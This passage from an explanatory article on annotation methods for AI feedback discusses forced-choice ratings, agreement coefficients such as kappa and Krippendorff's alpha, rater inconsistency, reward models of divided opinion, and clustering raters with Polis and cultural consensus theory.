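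Guerdan and colleagues then examined how forced choices affect the selection of AI judges, language models that rate other models' outputs in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge that agrees best with human ratings. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges selected this way using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using the fuller ratings. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked second to last when the researchers compared forced choices. The main cause was that people and models choose differently when more than one label seems reasonable, so a model may accept the same labels as the human raters but pick a different one when it has to choose.

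The 31% is the worst case, and it depends partly on assumptions. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate which other options they would have accepted. They varied the assumption over a range taken from the models' behaviour. Nobody knows whether real raters fall within that range, but the loss of information in the table doesn't depend on whether they do.

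A yes-or-no question is easy to fix by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. A clearly defined tie option does the same for a comparison of two answers. A 5-point scale is harder because it has 31 possible combinations of acceptable scores, so raters need to be able to tick several scores. That takes more effort and probably costs more. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small part of the data. In the simulations, 100 such pairs were enough to correct the rest almost as well as complete data.

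### What else to record

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They identified five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. These can look alike in the finished labels but need different remedies. A few extra questions on the form make them easier to tell apart.

On contested issues, the most useful extra question to ask raters is where they stand on the issue. Stray and colleagues could compare the approval of opposing sides because they knew which side each participant took. Party membership is a poor substitute, since many people disagree with their party about abortion or taxes. Asking just before the ratings may lead people to judge as partisans, and by the time the ratings are done, the answers they have read may have changed their minds. One way to avoid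 both problems is to ask a few days earlier, among questions about other issues.

Written reasons show what a rating was about. A rater who disliked an answer may have found a false figure in it or, like the opponent of school vouchers, objected to hearing the other side. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually keep no record of which guidelines they relied on, so nobody can later connect a label to the guideline behind it. But even annotators who must cite a guideline may decide on the label first and then look for a guideline that fits. Writing reasons also takes time, so it may be enough to ask for them on a random tenth of the items.

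The form should ask about confidence and strength of preference separately, because they are easy to confuse. A rater can be certain that two answers are almost equally good, or have no idea which of two very different medical answers is right. Some people are sure of everything, so a developer learns more from comparing one person's confidence ratings with each other than from comparing different people's.

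The form should offer both a tie and "cannot judge". Suppose that 30 of 100 raters prefer answer A, 20 prefer answer B, 40 find them equally good and 10 lack the knowledge to say. If the form offered only A and B, the result might be 55 to 45, which would look like a divided public even though half the raters had no preference to report. It also helps to split the tie into "both good" and "both bad", because a developer can use either answer in the first case and neither in the second. Some raters will click "cannot judge" to avoid reading a long text. If one person chooses it far more often than others who saw the same items, the developer should check that person's other ratings too.

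## Calculating agreement and separating error from disagreement

Once several raters have judged the same answers, a developer can calculate how much they agree. The usual measures can give very different numbers for the same ratings. They all describe pooled agreement and cannot distinguish careless mistakes from differences of opinion, so the developer needs to investigate the cause of a low figure.

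### Per cent agreement, kappa and alpha

Per cent agreement between two raters is the share of answers they judge alike. With more than two raters, researchers often calculate it for every pair and take the average. If three of four raters accept an answer and one rejects it, three of the six pairs agree, so agreement is 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead counts only the answers on which all raters agree, so the same answer scores zero.

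Ties further complicate the agreement rate. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas produced by AI systems. Two people made the same choice in 44% of cases and picked opposite winners in 10%. In the other 46%, one chose a tie and the other had a preference. It makes sense to report both the rate of agreement and the rate of opposite choices, because a rater who always chooses "tie" will never pick the opposite winner from another rater.

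Raters can also agree by luck. If two people never read the answers and each clicks "acceptable" on a random 90% of them, they will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The value of *p*ₑ is the sum, over all categories *c*, of the share of answers that rater 1 puts in *c* times the share that rater 2 puts there. As with Fleiss' kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

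Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. For yes-or-no ratings, *RedactionBench* (2026) gives these formulas:

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{2\,n_{u0}\,n_{u1}}{m_u - 1}, \qquad D_e = \frac{2\,n_0\,n_1}{n(n-1)}$$

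Answer *u* has *m* ratings, of which *n*ᵤ₁ are "yes" and *n*ᵤ₀ are "no". The totals over all answers are *n*₁ and *n*₀. On a 5-point scale, alpha can also account for how far apart two scores are. Researchers often square the difference, so that a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. Weighted versions of Cohen's kappa also account for distance.

The choice of agreement measure depends mostly on how many raters there are and which items each one rated. According to *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), Cohen's kappa is for two raters, Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters and unordered categories, and Krippendorff's alpha is for any number of raters and any type of scale. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, which makes it the practical choice for most AI projects, where many people each rate a small part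 of the data. Per cent agreement works with any categories and is the easiest to understand, so it is worth reporting alongside the chosen coefficient.

### The same agreement, but a different kappa

Suppose two raters judge two sets of 100 answers as acceptable or not. In each set, they disagree about ten answers, and each rater accepts five of those ten.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
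|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Set 2 | 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

In set 1, each rater accepts 50 answers. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. In set 2, each rater accepts 90 answers. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same, at 0.80 for set 1 and 0.45 for set 2.

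Whether the lower value is fair depends on what the ratings are for. Rater 1 rejected ten answers in set 2, and rater 2 rejected only five of those ten. A developer who relies on these raters to catch bad answers should worry about that disagreement, which is hard to see from per cent agreement. But a developer who only wants to know how often the model gives an acceptable answer need not worry about the low kappa, because both raters put the figure at 90%.

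Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa fell to 0.000 in some subsets because one annotator chose the common label every time. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for scores given to the form of legal summaries, although the scores were identical in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) points out that lopsided labels are common in safety ratings, because nearly every answer may get the same label on a question such as "is this a refusal?"

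Some researchers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers that the raters accept. In set 2, this gives a chance agreement of only 0.18 and an AC1 of 0.88, while set 1 stays at 0.80, which reverses the order of the two sets. Since a researcher could pick whichever coefficient gives the higher value, it's better to publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of the coefficients.

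Splitting the data by type of question can make alpha more misleading. Suppose set 1 consisted of 50 answers to harmless questions, of which both raters accepted 45, and 50 answers to dangerous questions, of which both rejected 45. The raters disagreed on the other five in each half. Alpha is 0.80 for the whole set but −0.04 for each half, because almost all the labels within a half are the same. *RedactionBench*, which tests the removal of sensitive information from text, includes such separate alphas only to show that they fail. A developer who wants to compare agreement on facts with agreement on values should first check how lopsided the labels are in each category.

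### Why fixed thresholds mislead

Many researchers judge a coefficient by a fixed threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls kappas above 0.6 acceptable and above 0.8 strong, and many users of alpha follow Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. But *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, reports that critics find such thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks, and warns that scores from different measures are not always comparable. With a threshold of 0.67, set 1 would pass and set 2 would fail, although the raters disagreed about ten answers in each.

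A threshold also implies more precision than most samples can support. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), two experts judged whether about 160 AI answers on news and politics were neutral. For the roughly 100 that did not pass, they also recorded whether each leaned left, right or neither way.

| | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
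| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

The researchers had set their minimum at 0.67, so neutrality passed and political lean just missed. But both intervals include 0.67, and they overlap so much that the experts may well have agreed equally often on the two tasks. In an earlier round with about 60 answers, political lean had passed with 0.68. For the study, experts also flagged state-controlled sources, with an alpha of 0.93 in one set of sources and 0.69 in another, where state-controlled sources were rare.

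The experts applied a flowchart, designed by senior experts, that sorts each question by type and then sets rules for the answer. If a user asks for a speech in favour of one side, for example, a model that writes it counts as neutral and one that refuses does not. An alpha of 0.72 shows that two people could apply these rules fairly consistently, but it does not show that the rules capture neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere. When the two experts disagreed, a senior expert settled the label. Under the method, a larger group decides deep disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. The researchers admit that a single final label can hide important ambiguity.

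If a developer instead asks people for their own views on a contested value question, a low alpha may be the correct result.

### Asking the same rater twice

The simplest way to detect inconsistency is to have raters judge the same answers again without seeing their earlier ratings. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Close calls are probably the least stable. In the small retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, described earlier, participants who had slightly preferred one answer chose the same answer three days later in only 17 of 29 cases (59%). For the remaining comparisons, the figure works out to 34 of 46 (74%). The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where raters had a strong preference.

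A retest gives a baseline for agreement between raters. Suppose two people hold identical opinions on some yes-or-no questions, but each clicks the wrong button 15% of the time. Each will match their own earlier rating about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), and they will match each other equally often. Misclicks alone would make their ratings differ about a quarter of the time.

Now suppose that they match each other only 60% of the time. Let *d* be the share of answers on which their opinions really differ. On those answers, their ratings match only if exactly one of them slips, which happens about 25% of the time:

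$$0.60 = 0.75\,(1 - d) + 0.25\,d$$

This gives *d* = 0.30, so they hold different opinions on about 30% of the answers, and slips account for the rest of the disagreement.

The calculation assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every answer, which is rarely exactly true. Raters who remember their first choice will look more consistent than they are, while those who have changed their minds will look less consistent. Waiting a few weeks between ratings makes raters less likely to remember their first choice but gives them more time to change their minds.

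### Having raters check the reasons

A retest can show that a rater gave two different answers, but not which one was the mistake. Written reasons can help identify it, especially if the raters review them later. In VariErr, a dataset from 2024, four annotators looked at 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained each label. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. If an annotator rejects their own earlier explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If they stand by it and a colleague also finds it sensible, the disagreement is more likely to be genuine.

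Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used this dataset to test a statistical model that separates a rater's own view from inconsistency in expressing it. In its simplest form, as a sum, the rating that rater *i* gives to answer *j* on occasion *t* is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij} + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

- μ is the view of the answer that raters share.
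- δ is the difference between this rater's own view of the answer and the shared one.
- β is the effect of anything that makes the answer hard for everybody to judge, such as ambiguous wording.
- ρ is the rater's general tendency, for instance to be strict.
- σ is whatever affects the rater on that occasion, such as tiredness or distraction.

Suppose the shared view of an answer about rent control is 3.5 on a 5-point scale, and its wording is clear (β = 0). A rater who thinks it is a full point worse, is generally strict by 0.3, and is in a generous mood (σ = 0.4) will give it 2.6. One score isn't enough to recover these components. But if the rater scores the answer again, only σ changes, so the variance of the difference between the first and second scores is twice the variance of σ. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.7, σ has a variance of about 0.25. If different raters'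 scores for the same answer have a variance of 0.90, inconsistency accounts for a little over a quarter of it, and stable differences between raters account for the rest. A rater's average over many answers then shows how strict they are in general, which leaves δ, their view of this particular answer.

VariErr's labels are categories, so Chew and colleagues modeled the probability of an error instead of a score. Their results depended heavily on how they defined an error. When it meant departing from the consensus label, error rates varied more between items than between annotators. They varied widely between annotators, and hardly at all between items, when an error meant rejecting one's own earlier explanation. A typical annotator rejected about 7% of their own labels, and the model's estimated range within one standard deviation was roughly 2% to 21%. The odds of departing from the consensus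 were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. Annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that many of these departures were deliberate readings.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared truth, but their numbers look more mixed. When annotators judged each other's explanations, the item mattered almost as much as how strict the judge was. The best evidence of shared outlooks would be particular pairs of people repeatedly accepting each other's reasons, but this pattern was much weaker. The researchers also acknowledge that such pairs may share a shortcut or the same training, and four annotators are very few for estimating how much annotators differ. The method is more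 useful than this result, but it needs repeated ratings, which few datasets contain.

### What divides raters of everyday answers

If a developer has neither retests nor written reasons, someone can still read the answers that raters disagreed on and look for likely causes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets of mostly ordinary requests to chatbots. The figures on disagreement that Xu and colleagues cite come from this study, which first appeared in 2024.

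MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. Its public version had left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the full set. They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Different raters strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Kappa, weighted by the squared distance between ratings, was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

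Three of the researchers then examined 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
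| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Most of these causes are matters of taste. One person wanted 53 words on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace, and another wanted 356. In another example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). In one answer the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. Both were reasonable readings of an unclear request.

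Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not annotation error. Their evidence for preferences is better than their evidence against annotation error. "Errors" in the table means mistakes in the AI answers that some raters missed or took less seriously. If a tired rater clicked the wrong button, nothing in the two answers would reveal it, and a researcher looking for a cause would probably attribute the disagreement to a difference between the answers, such as length. The study had no retest to catch such slips. The researchers' labels for the causes of disagreement were also only moderately consistent, with alphas of 0.68 and 0.62.

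The researchers then tested reward models trained on such data. A good reward model should give two answers similar rewards if people are divided between them. A model trained on the averaged HelpSteer2 scores still clearly favoured one answer when raters disagreed. It scored the preferred answer an average of 1.57 points higher when raters agreed on the winner, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions.

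The researchers also tested whether a small lead indicates divided opinion. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a random pair that raters disagreed on has a smaller lead than a random pair they agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5, and the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when they were trained on every individual rating.

Part of the difficulty is that one number per answer can't distinguish indifference from division. If everyone finds two answers equally good, their rewards should be equal, but the same is true if half the raters love the first and half love the second. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a mean and a spread for each answer's reward:

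$$r_A \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_A, \sigma_A^2)$$

They treated a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. For two answers with equal mean rewards, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences if the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% strong preferences for each answer. These models picked the preferred answer about as often as the standard ones and raised the AUROC for detecting divided pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These results are better than guessing, but the models would still miss many divided pairs.

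Two later papers try to improve on models of this type. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that preference data alone can't always determine each answer's mean and standard deviation. For example, doubling all the means and standard deviations doesn't change the predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another. The paper shows that two reference points, or anchors, solve the problem, and reports better results than earlier methods on both datasets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) drops the bell curve, which has only one peak and so fits badly when half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. Its model predicted distributions with several peaks more often on examples where people disagreed strongly.

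AI judges were no better at recognising divided opinion. Zhang and colleagues had one compare pairs of MultiPref answers and allowed it to declare a tie. It named a winner in 73% of pairs on which raters agreed and in 74% of those on which they diverged. When raters disagreed over whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When a request was unclear, it gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. A model that always asks for clarification would therefore score lower, even though many users might prefer that policy.

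The same problem affected WildBench, a public test that uses an AI judge. Zhang and colleagues used one of their new reward models to find the test's 50 most divisive questions, and 21 of these involved a choice between complying and refusing. The judge favoured compliance every time. The researchers recommend removing such questions from tests of general ability. That would make the scores fairer, but developers would need another way to evaluate how models handle contested requests. The judges date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

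### When disagreement has a direction

Slips should push ratings up about as often as down. In the two sets of 100 answers above, each rater was the lenient one on five of the ten splits, as slips would produce. If the same rater had been lenient on nine of the ten, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it produces a result at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The developer can run this test on ratings it already has.

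In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists used eight 5-point scales to score 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health, on subjects ranging from attention problems to suicide. They had first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences. Disagreements between psychiatrists A and C still had a clear direction. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, and they gave the same score in 33%.

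Agreement was poor on all eight scales. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers concerning suicide than about those concerning attention disorders. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on the 5-point scale.

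Alpha was lowest, at −0.20, for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer conveys the limits of an AI model. A's average score was 3.8 and C's was 2.1. A constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative, so the result doesn't have to mean, as Jafari and colleagues say it does, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. If A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although they would never have disagreed about which of two answers was better. (Cohen's kappa for the same scores would be 0.) The real scores were close to this, because C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers.

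Interviews afterwards showed why. C gave a high score only if the answer reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their general priorities also differed. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. C stressed that a reply suited to one culture may be wrong for another.

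A rubric rule requiring every answer to include the reminder would easily have raised agreement on boundaries, but whoever wrote it would have decided the question on which A and C disagree. Jafari and colleagues object similarly that longer training sessions might only teach experts to conform. Their evidence is limited because all three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and because each scored every answer only once, so nobody knows how consistent each rater was. C's steady 2s don't look like mistakes, but some of the disagreement on the other scales may well come from inconsistency.

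Many developers would average the three scores. Suppose an answer recommends seeing a doctor but never mentions that it comes from an AI. If A gives it a 4 for handling the matter well and C gives it a 2 for leaving out something essential, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, though neither of them thinks it is mediocre. As Jafari and colleagues argue, a model trained on such averages would learn a standard that none of the experts holds.

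Averaging also gives C less influence than it seems to. C gave 92% of the answers the same score, which lowers their averages by the same amount, so A and B alone determine how those answers rank. Subtracting each rater's mean, a common correction for strict and lenient raters, would not help, because C's 2s would then count as roughly average and C's objection that nearly every answer lacked a necessary warning would disappear from the data.

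## Finding the groups behind a disagreement

An average can describe an opinion that nobody holds, as it did with the three psychiatrists. To find out whether this has happened, a developer has to compare how the same raters judged several answers. Here are six imaginary raters who scored four answers about gun control from 1 to 5:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
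| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Rater 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All four answers have mediocre average scores because raters 1 to 3 like the first two and reject the others, while raters 4 to 6 do the opposite. One column alone could not show this, because scores of 5, 4, 5, 1, 2 and 1 might also come from six people who differ for unrelated reasons. The evidence for two camps is that the same raters give similar scores to each other on all four answers.

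The correlation between two raters' scores measures how closely the scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 0.8 for raters 1 and 2, and −1 for raters 1 and 4. If all raters share one opinion and differ only by some scatter, nearly every pair will have a positive correlation. With two opposed camps, correlations are positive within each camp and negative between them. If the raters' scores are unrelated, correlations are near zero. A constant gap between a strict and a lenient rater doesn't affect their correlation.

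Four answers are far too few in practice. Two people with unrelated opinions would have a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about one time in five. With 40 answers, that would almost never happen.

### Groups fixed in advance

The simplest way to look for camps is to sort the raters before looking at their ratings. According to *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), the discussion platform Remesh usually uses groups that the organisers chose beforehand, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project. Remesh scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Fixed groups let a developer set quotas, and nobody can redraw them later to get a more convenient result.

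Stray and colleagues searched past opinion surveys for a standard question on each issue, such as "Should abortion be legal?", and used it to group participants by their position. They called the sides "for" and "against", which meant they didn't have to assume that all issues divide people along the same left-right axis.

Labels such as gender or age can hide a division if they predict views poorly. Suppose raters fall into two equally large camps, and 90% of one and 10% of the other approve of an answer. If 60% of men and 40% of women belong to the first camp, approval is 58% among men and 42% among women. Grouped by gender, the answer looks mildly divisive, even though nine in ten members of the second camp don't approve of it. A developer should check how closely a label matches raters' stated positions before using it as a substitute for them.

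Even well-chosen labels reveal only the divisions that someone thought to look for. An algorithm can instead find groups in the ratings.

### How Polis finds groups

Polis is an open-source website that groups people by their votes on short statements about a public question. Taiwan used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber, and Anthropic later used it for Collective Constitutional AI, a project to write rules for a language model with the public's help. The algorithm uses only the votes, not the content of the statements, so a developer could also use it to group raters by their approvals and disapprovals of AI answers.

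Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out the method:

1. The organiser asks a question and usually supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also submit statements for others to vote on.
2. The software records these votes as +1, −1 and 0. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven votes.
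3. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which participants' votes vary most, then a second direction that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. This gives each participant a position on a two-dimensional map. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre, so the software moves them outwards by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ the number this person voted on. For someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements, the factor is 2.
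4. An algorithm called k-means places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Polis tries two to five groups. It picks the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own group and to the others.
5. The software scores each statement by how far all the groups agree with it.

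After filtering, the Uber discussion had 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The participants formed two groups, one for Uber and one against it. The first direction on the map captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map leaves out more than 70%. Nearly everyone, including taxi drivers, saw Uber's arrival as a chance to improve transport services. Wording mattered a great deal, as the anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could be better.

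The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the nonprofit behind Polis, explains the score in the last step. For each group *g*, the software estimates the probability that a member will agree with statement *s*, then multiplies the estimates:

$$C(s) = \prod_g \frac{A_g(s) + 1}{N_g(s) + 2}$$

*A* is the number of people in the group who agree, and *N* is the number who voted on the statement. Adding 1 to *A* and 2 to *N* makes the estimate one half when there are no votes, and keeps one or two votes from pushing it to 0 or 1.

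In the earlier example of groups P (75 raters) and Q (25 raters), 66 people in P and 4 in Q approved of answer 1, and 49 and 16 approved of answer 2. The two answers' scores are

$$C(1) = \frac{67}{77} \times \frac{5}{27} \approx 0.16, \qquad C(2) = \frac{50}{77} \times \frac{17}{27} \approx 0.41$$

Answer 2 scores much higher than answer 1, although answer 1 has the higher pooled approval. Under the formula, even one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low.

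Scores from discussions with different numbers of groups are not comparable. A statement with 70% agreement in every group scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five, because there are more numbers to multiply.

Multiplying the groups' approval rates can also give lopsided results a higher score, as Blair and colleagues show with groups of 70 and 30 people. Suppose 60 people approve of a statement. If they make up 60% of each group, the product of the two rates is 0.36. If they are 30 people from the large group (43%) and everyone in the small one, the product rises to 0.43. Remesh's minimum is higher for the even split, at 60% against 43%, so it suits a developer who wants both sides to be about equally satisfied.

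### What the Polis groups depend on

Polis always divides participants into groups, because its algorithm cannot choose fewer than two. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis discussions and found that about three-quarters of those with a recorded number of groups had two. Finding two groups is therefore weak evidence that the participants were divided into two camps.

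The order in which votes arrive can also affect the final groups, because Polis saves time by starting each new calculation from the result of the previous one. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone. The result matched Polis's number in 70 of 112 discussions, was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are more accurate, and The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* says there is no one "right way" to detect groups. But if two reasonable calculations often give different numbers of groups, a developer should not attach much importance to the exact number.

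In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) objects to three of the steps. Filling gaps with averages attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data. K-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their position. Grossi reports no experiment on how much harm these steps do in practice.

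Blair and colleagues tested the whole procedure on data from French voters who said which of the 12 candidates in the 2007 presidential election they approved of. Although 47% of voters approved of the centrist François Bayrou, he came 11th on the Polis score because of how the algorithm had divided the voters. The researchers then hid part of the data and imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show. When they hid most of the votes, the ranking tended to run opposite to the one from the complete data. Real discussions are often this sparse. In the median Polis dataset in a public collection, participants had cast only 15.5% of all possible votes.

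The researchers were promoting rival scores, which ranked Bayrou first and were much more stable when votes were missing. Their test compared each score with its own result on complete data, so it shows that the Polis score is unstable but not which score best identifies common ground. They also formed the groups all at once, without Polis's step-by-step updating.

Their own approach uses several groupings of the raters rather than one. To score an answer, they take each of the other answers in turn and divide the raters into those who approve of it and those who don't. In one version, they take the lower of the two sides' approval rates for the answer being scored, then average these lower rates across all the divisions. Suppose the six raters in the table also judged a fifth answer, and raters 1, 2, 4 and 5 approved of it. If ratings of 4 and 5 count as approval, each of the first four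 answers separates raters 1 to 3 from raters 4 to 6. Two-thirds of each side approve of answer 5, so it scores 0.67. Answer 1 scores only 0.125, because the lower approval rate is 0 when the raters are divided by answer 2, 3 or 4, and 0.5 when they are divided by answer 5.

This avoids clustering, but the result still depends on the choice of items. Suppose 100 raters are evenly split on abortion and on carbon taxes, and their views on the two topics are unrelated. If they rate ten answers about abortion and two about carbon taxes, k-means will probably find the two abortion camps. If they instead rate ten answers about carbon taxes and two about abortion, it will probably find the two tax camps, even though the raters and their opinions are the same.

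Polis organisers influence the groups in this way whenever they write statements. In Gelauff's data, the median organiser wrote 23 statements before voting began. Participants disagreed in 29% of their votes on such statements, compared with 17% for statements by other participants. Organisers apparently write more divisive statements, though part of the gap may come from the way Polis chooses what to show next. Its formula favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes each, a statement that everyone supported is 121 times as likely to appear as an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed. (A software error switched this preference off between March 2025 and July 2026.)

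### Cultural consensus theory

In 1986, Romney, Weller and Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, a method for estimating a group's shared answers when the researcher doesn't know them. For example, an anthropologist might ask villagers which plants cure a fever. The method assumes that the villagers share one answer key and that some know it better than others. If so, the villagers who agree most with everyone else probably know it best, so their answers should count for more.

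Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use the following version:

1. Correlate each respondent's answers with those of every other respondent, and put the correlations in a square table.
2. Calculate the table's first eigenvector. This is a list with one number per respondent, v₁ to v_N, which describes the strongest pattern in the correlations. The corresponding eigenvalue, λ₁, measures the strength of that pattern, and further eigenvalues do the same for weaker patterns.
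3. Give each respondent a competence score. Q₉₉ is the 99th percentile of the absolute values in the list, and dividing by it makes samples of different sizes comparable:

$$c_n = \frac{|v_n|}{Q_{99}}$$

4. Calculate the share of variance that the strongest pattern explains:

$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_N}$$

5. Estimate the consensus answer to each question *m* as an average of the respondents' answers R, weighted by competence:

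$$\tilde{y}_m = \frac{\sum_n c_n R_{nm}}{\sum_n c_n}$$

"Competence" here means closeness to the group's pattern, not correctness. In a group where most people have the same mistaken ideas about geography, someone who knows the right answers will get a low competence score. On value questions, a low score may only mean that a person holds a minority view. Weighting answers by competence can then reduce a minority's influence further. If a third of the respondents share an outlook unrelated to the majority's, the strongest pattern will reflect only the majority's outlook, and the minority will have almost no influence on the "consensus".

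The eigenvalues help check whether there is one answer key. Suppose raters 4 to 6 in the table reversed their scores, so that each 1 became a 5 and each 2 became a 4. All six raters would then share one opinion with a little scatter. The first row below shows the result, and the other rows show what happens when the assumption of a single answer key fails. The last two rows assume that the raters judged many more answers.

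| Six raters | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared opinion | 5.6 | 0.4 | 93% |
| Two opposed camps, as in the table | 5.6 | 0.4 | 93% |
| Two camps with unrelated opinions | 2.8 | 2.8 | 47% |
| No shared opinions at all | about 1 | about 1 | about 17% |

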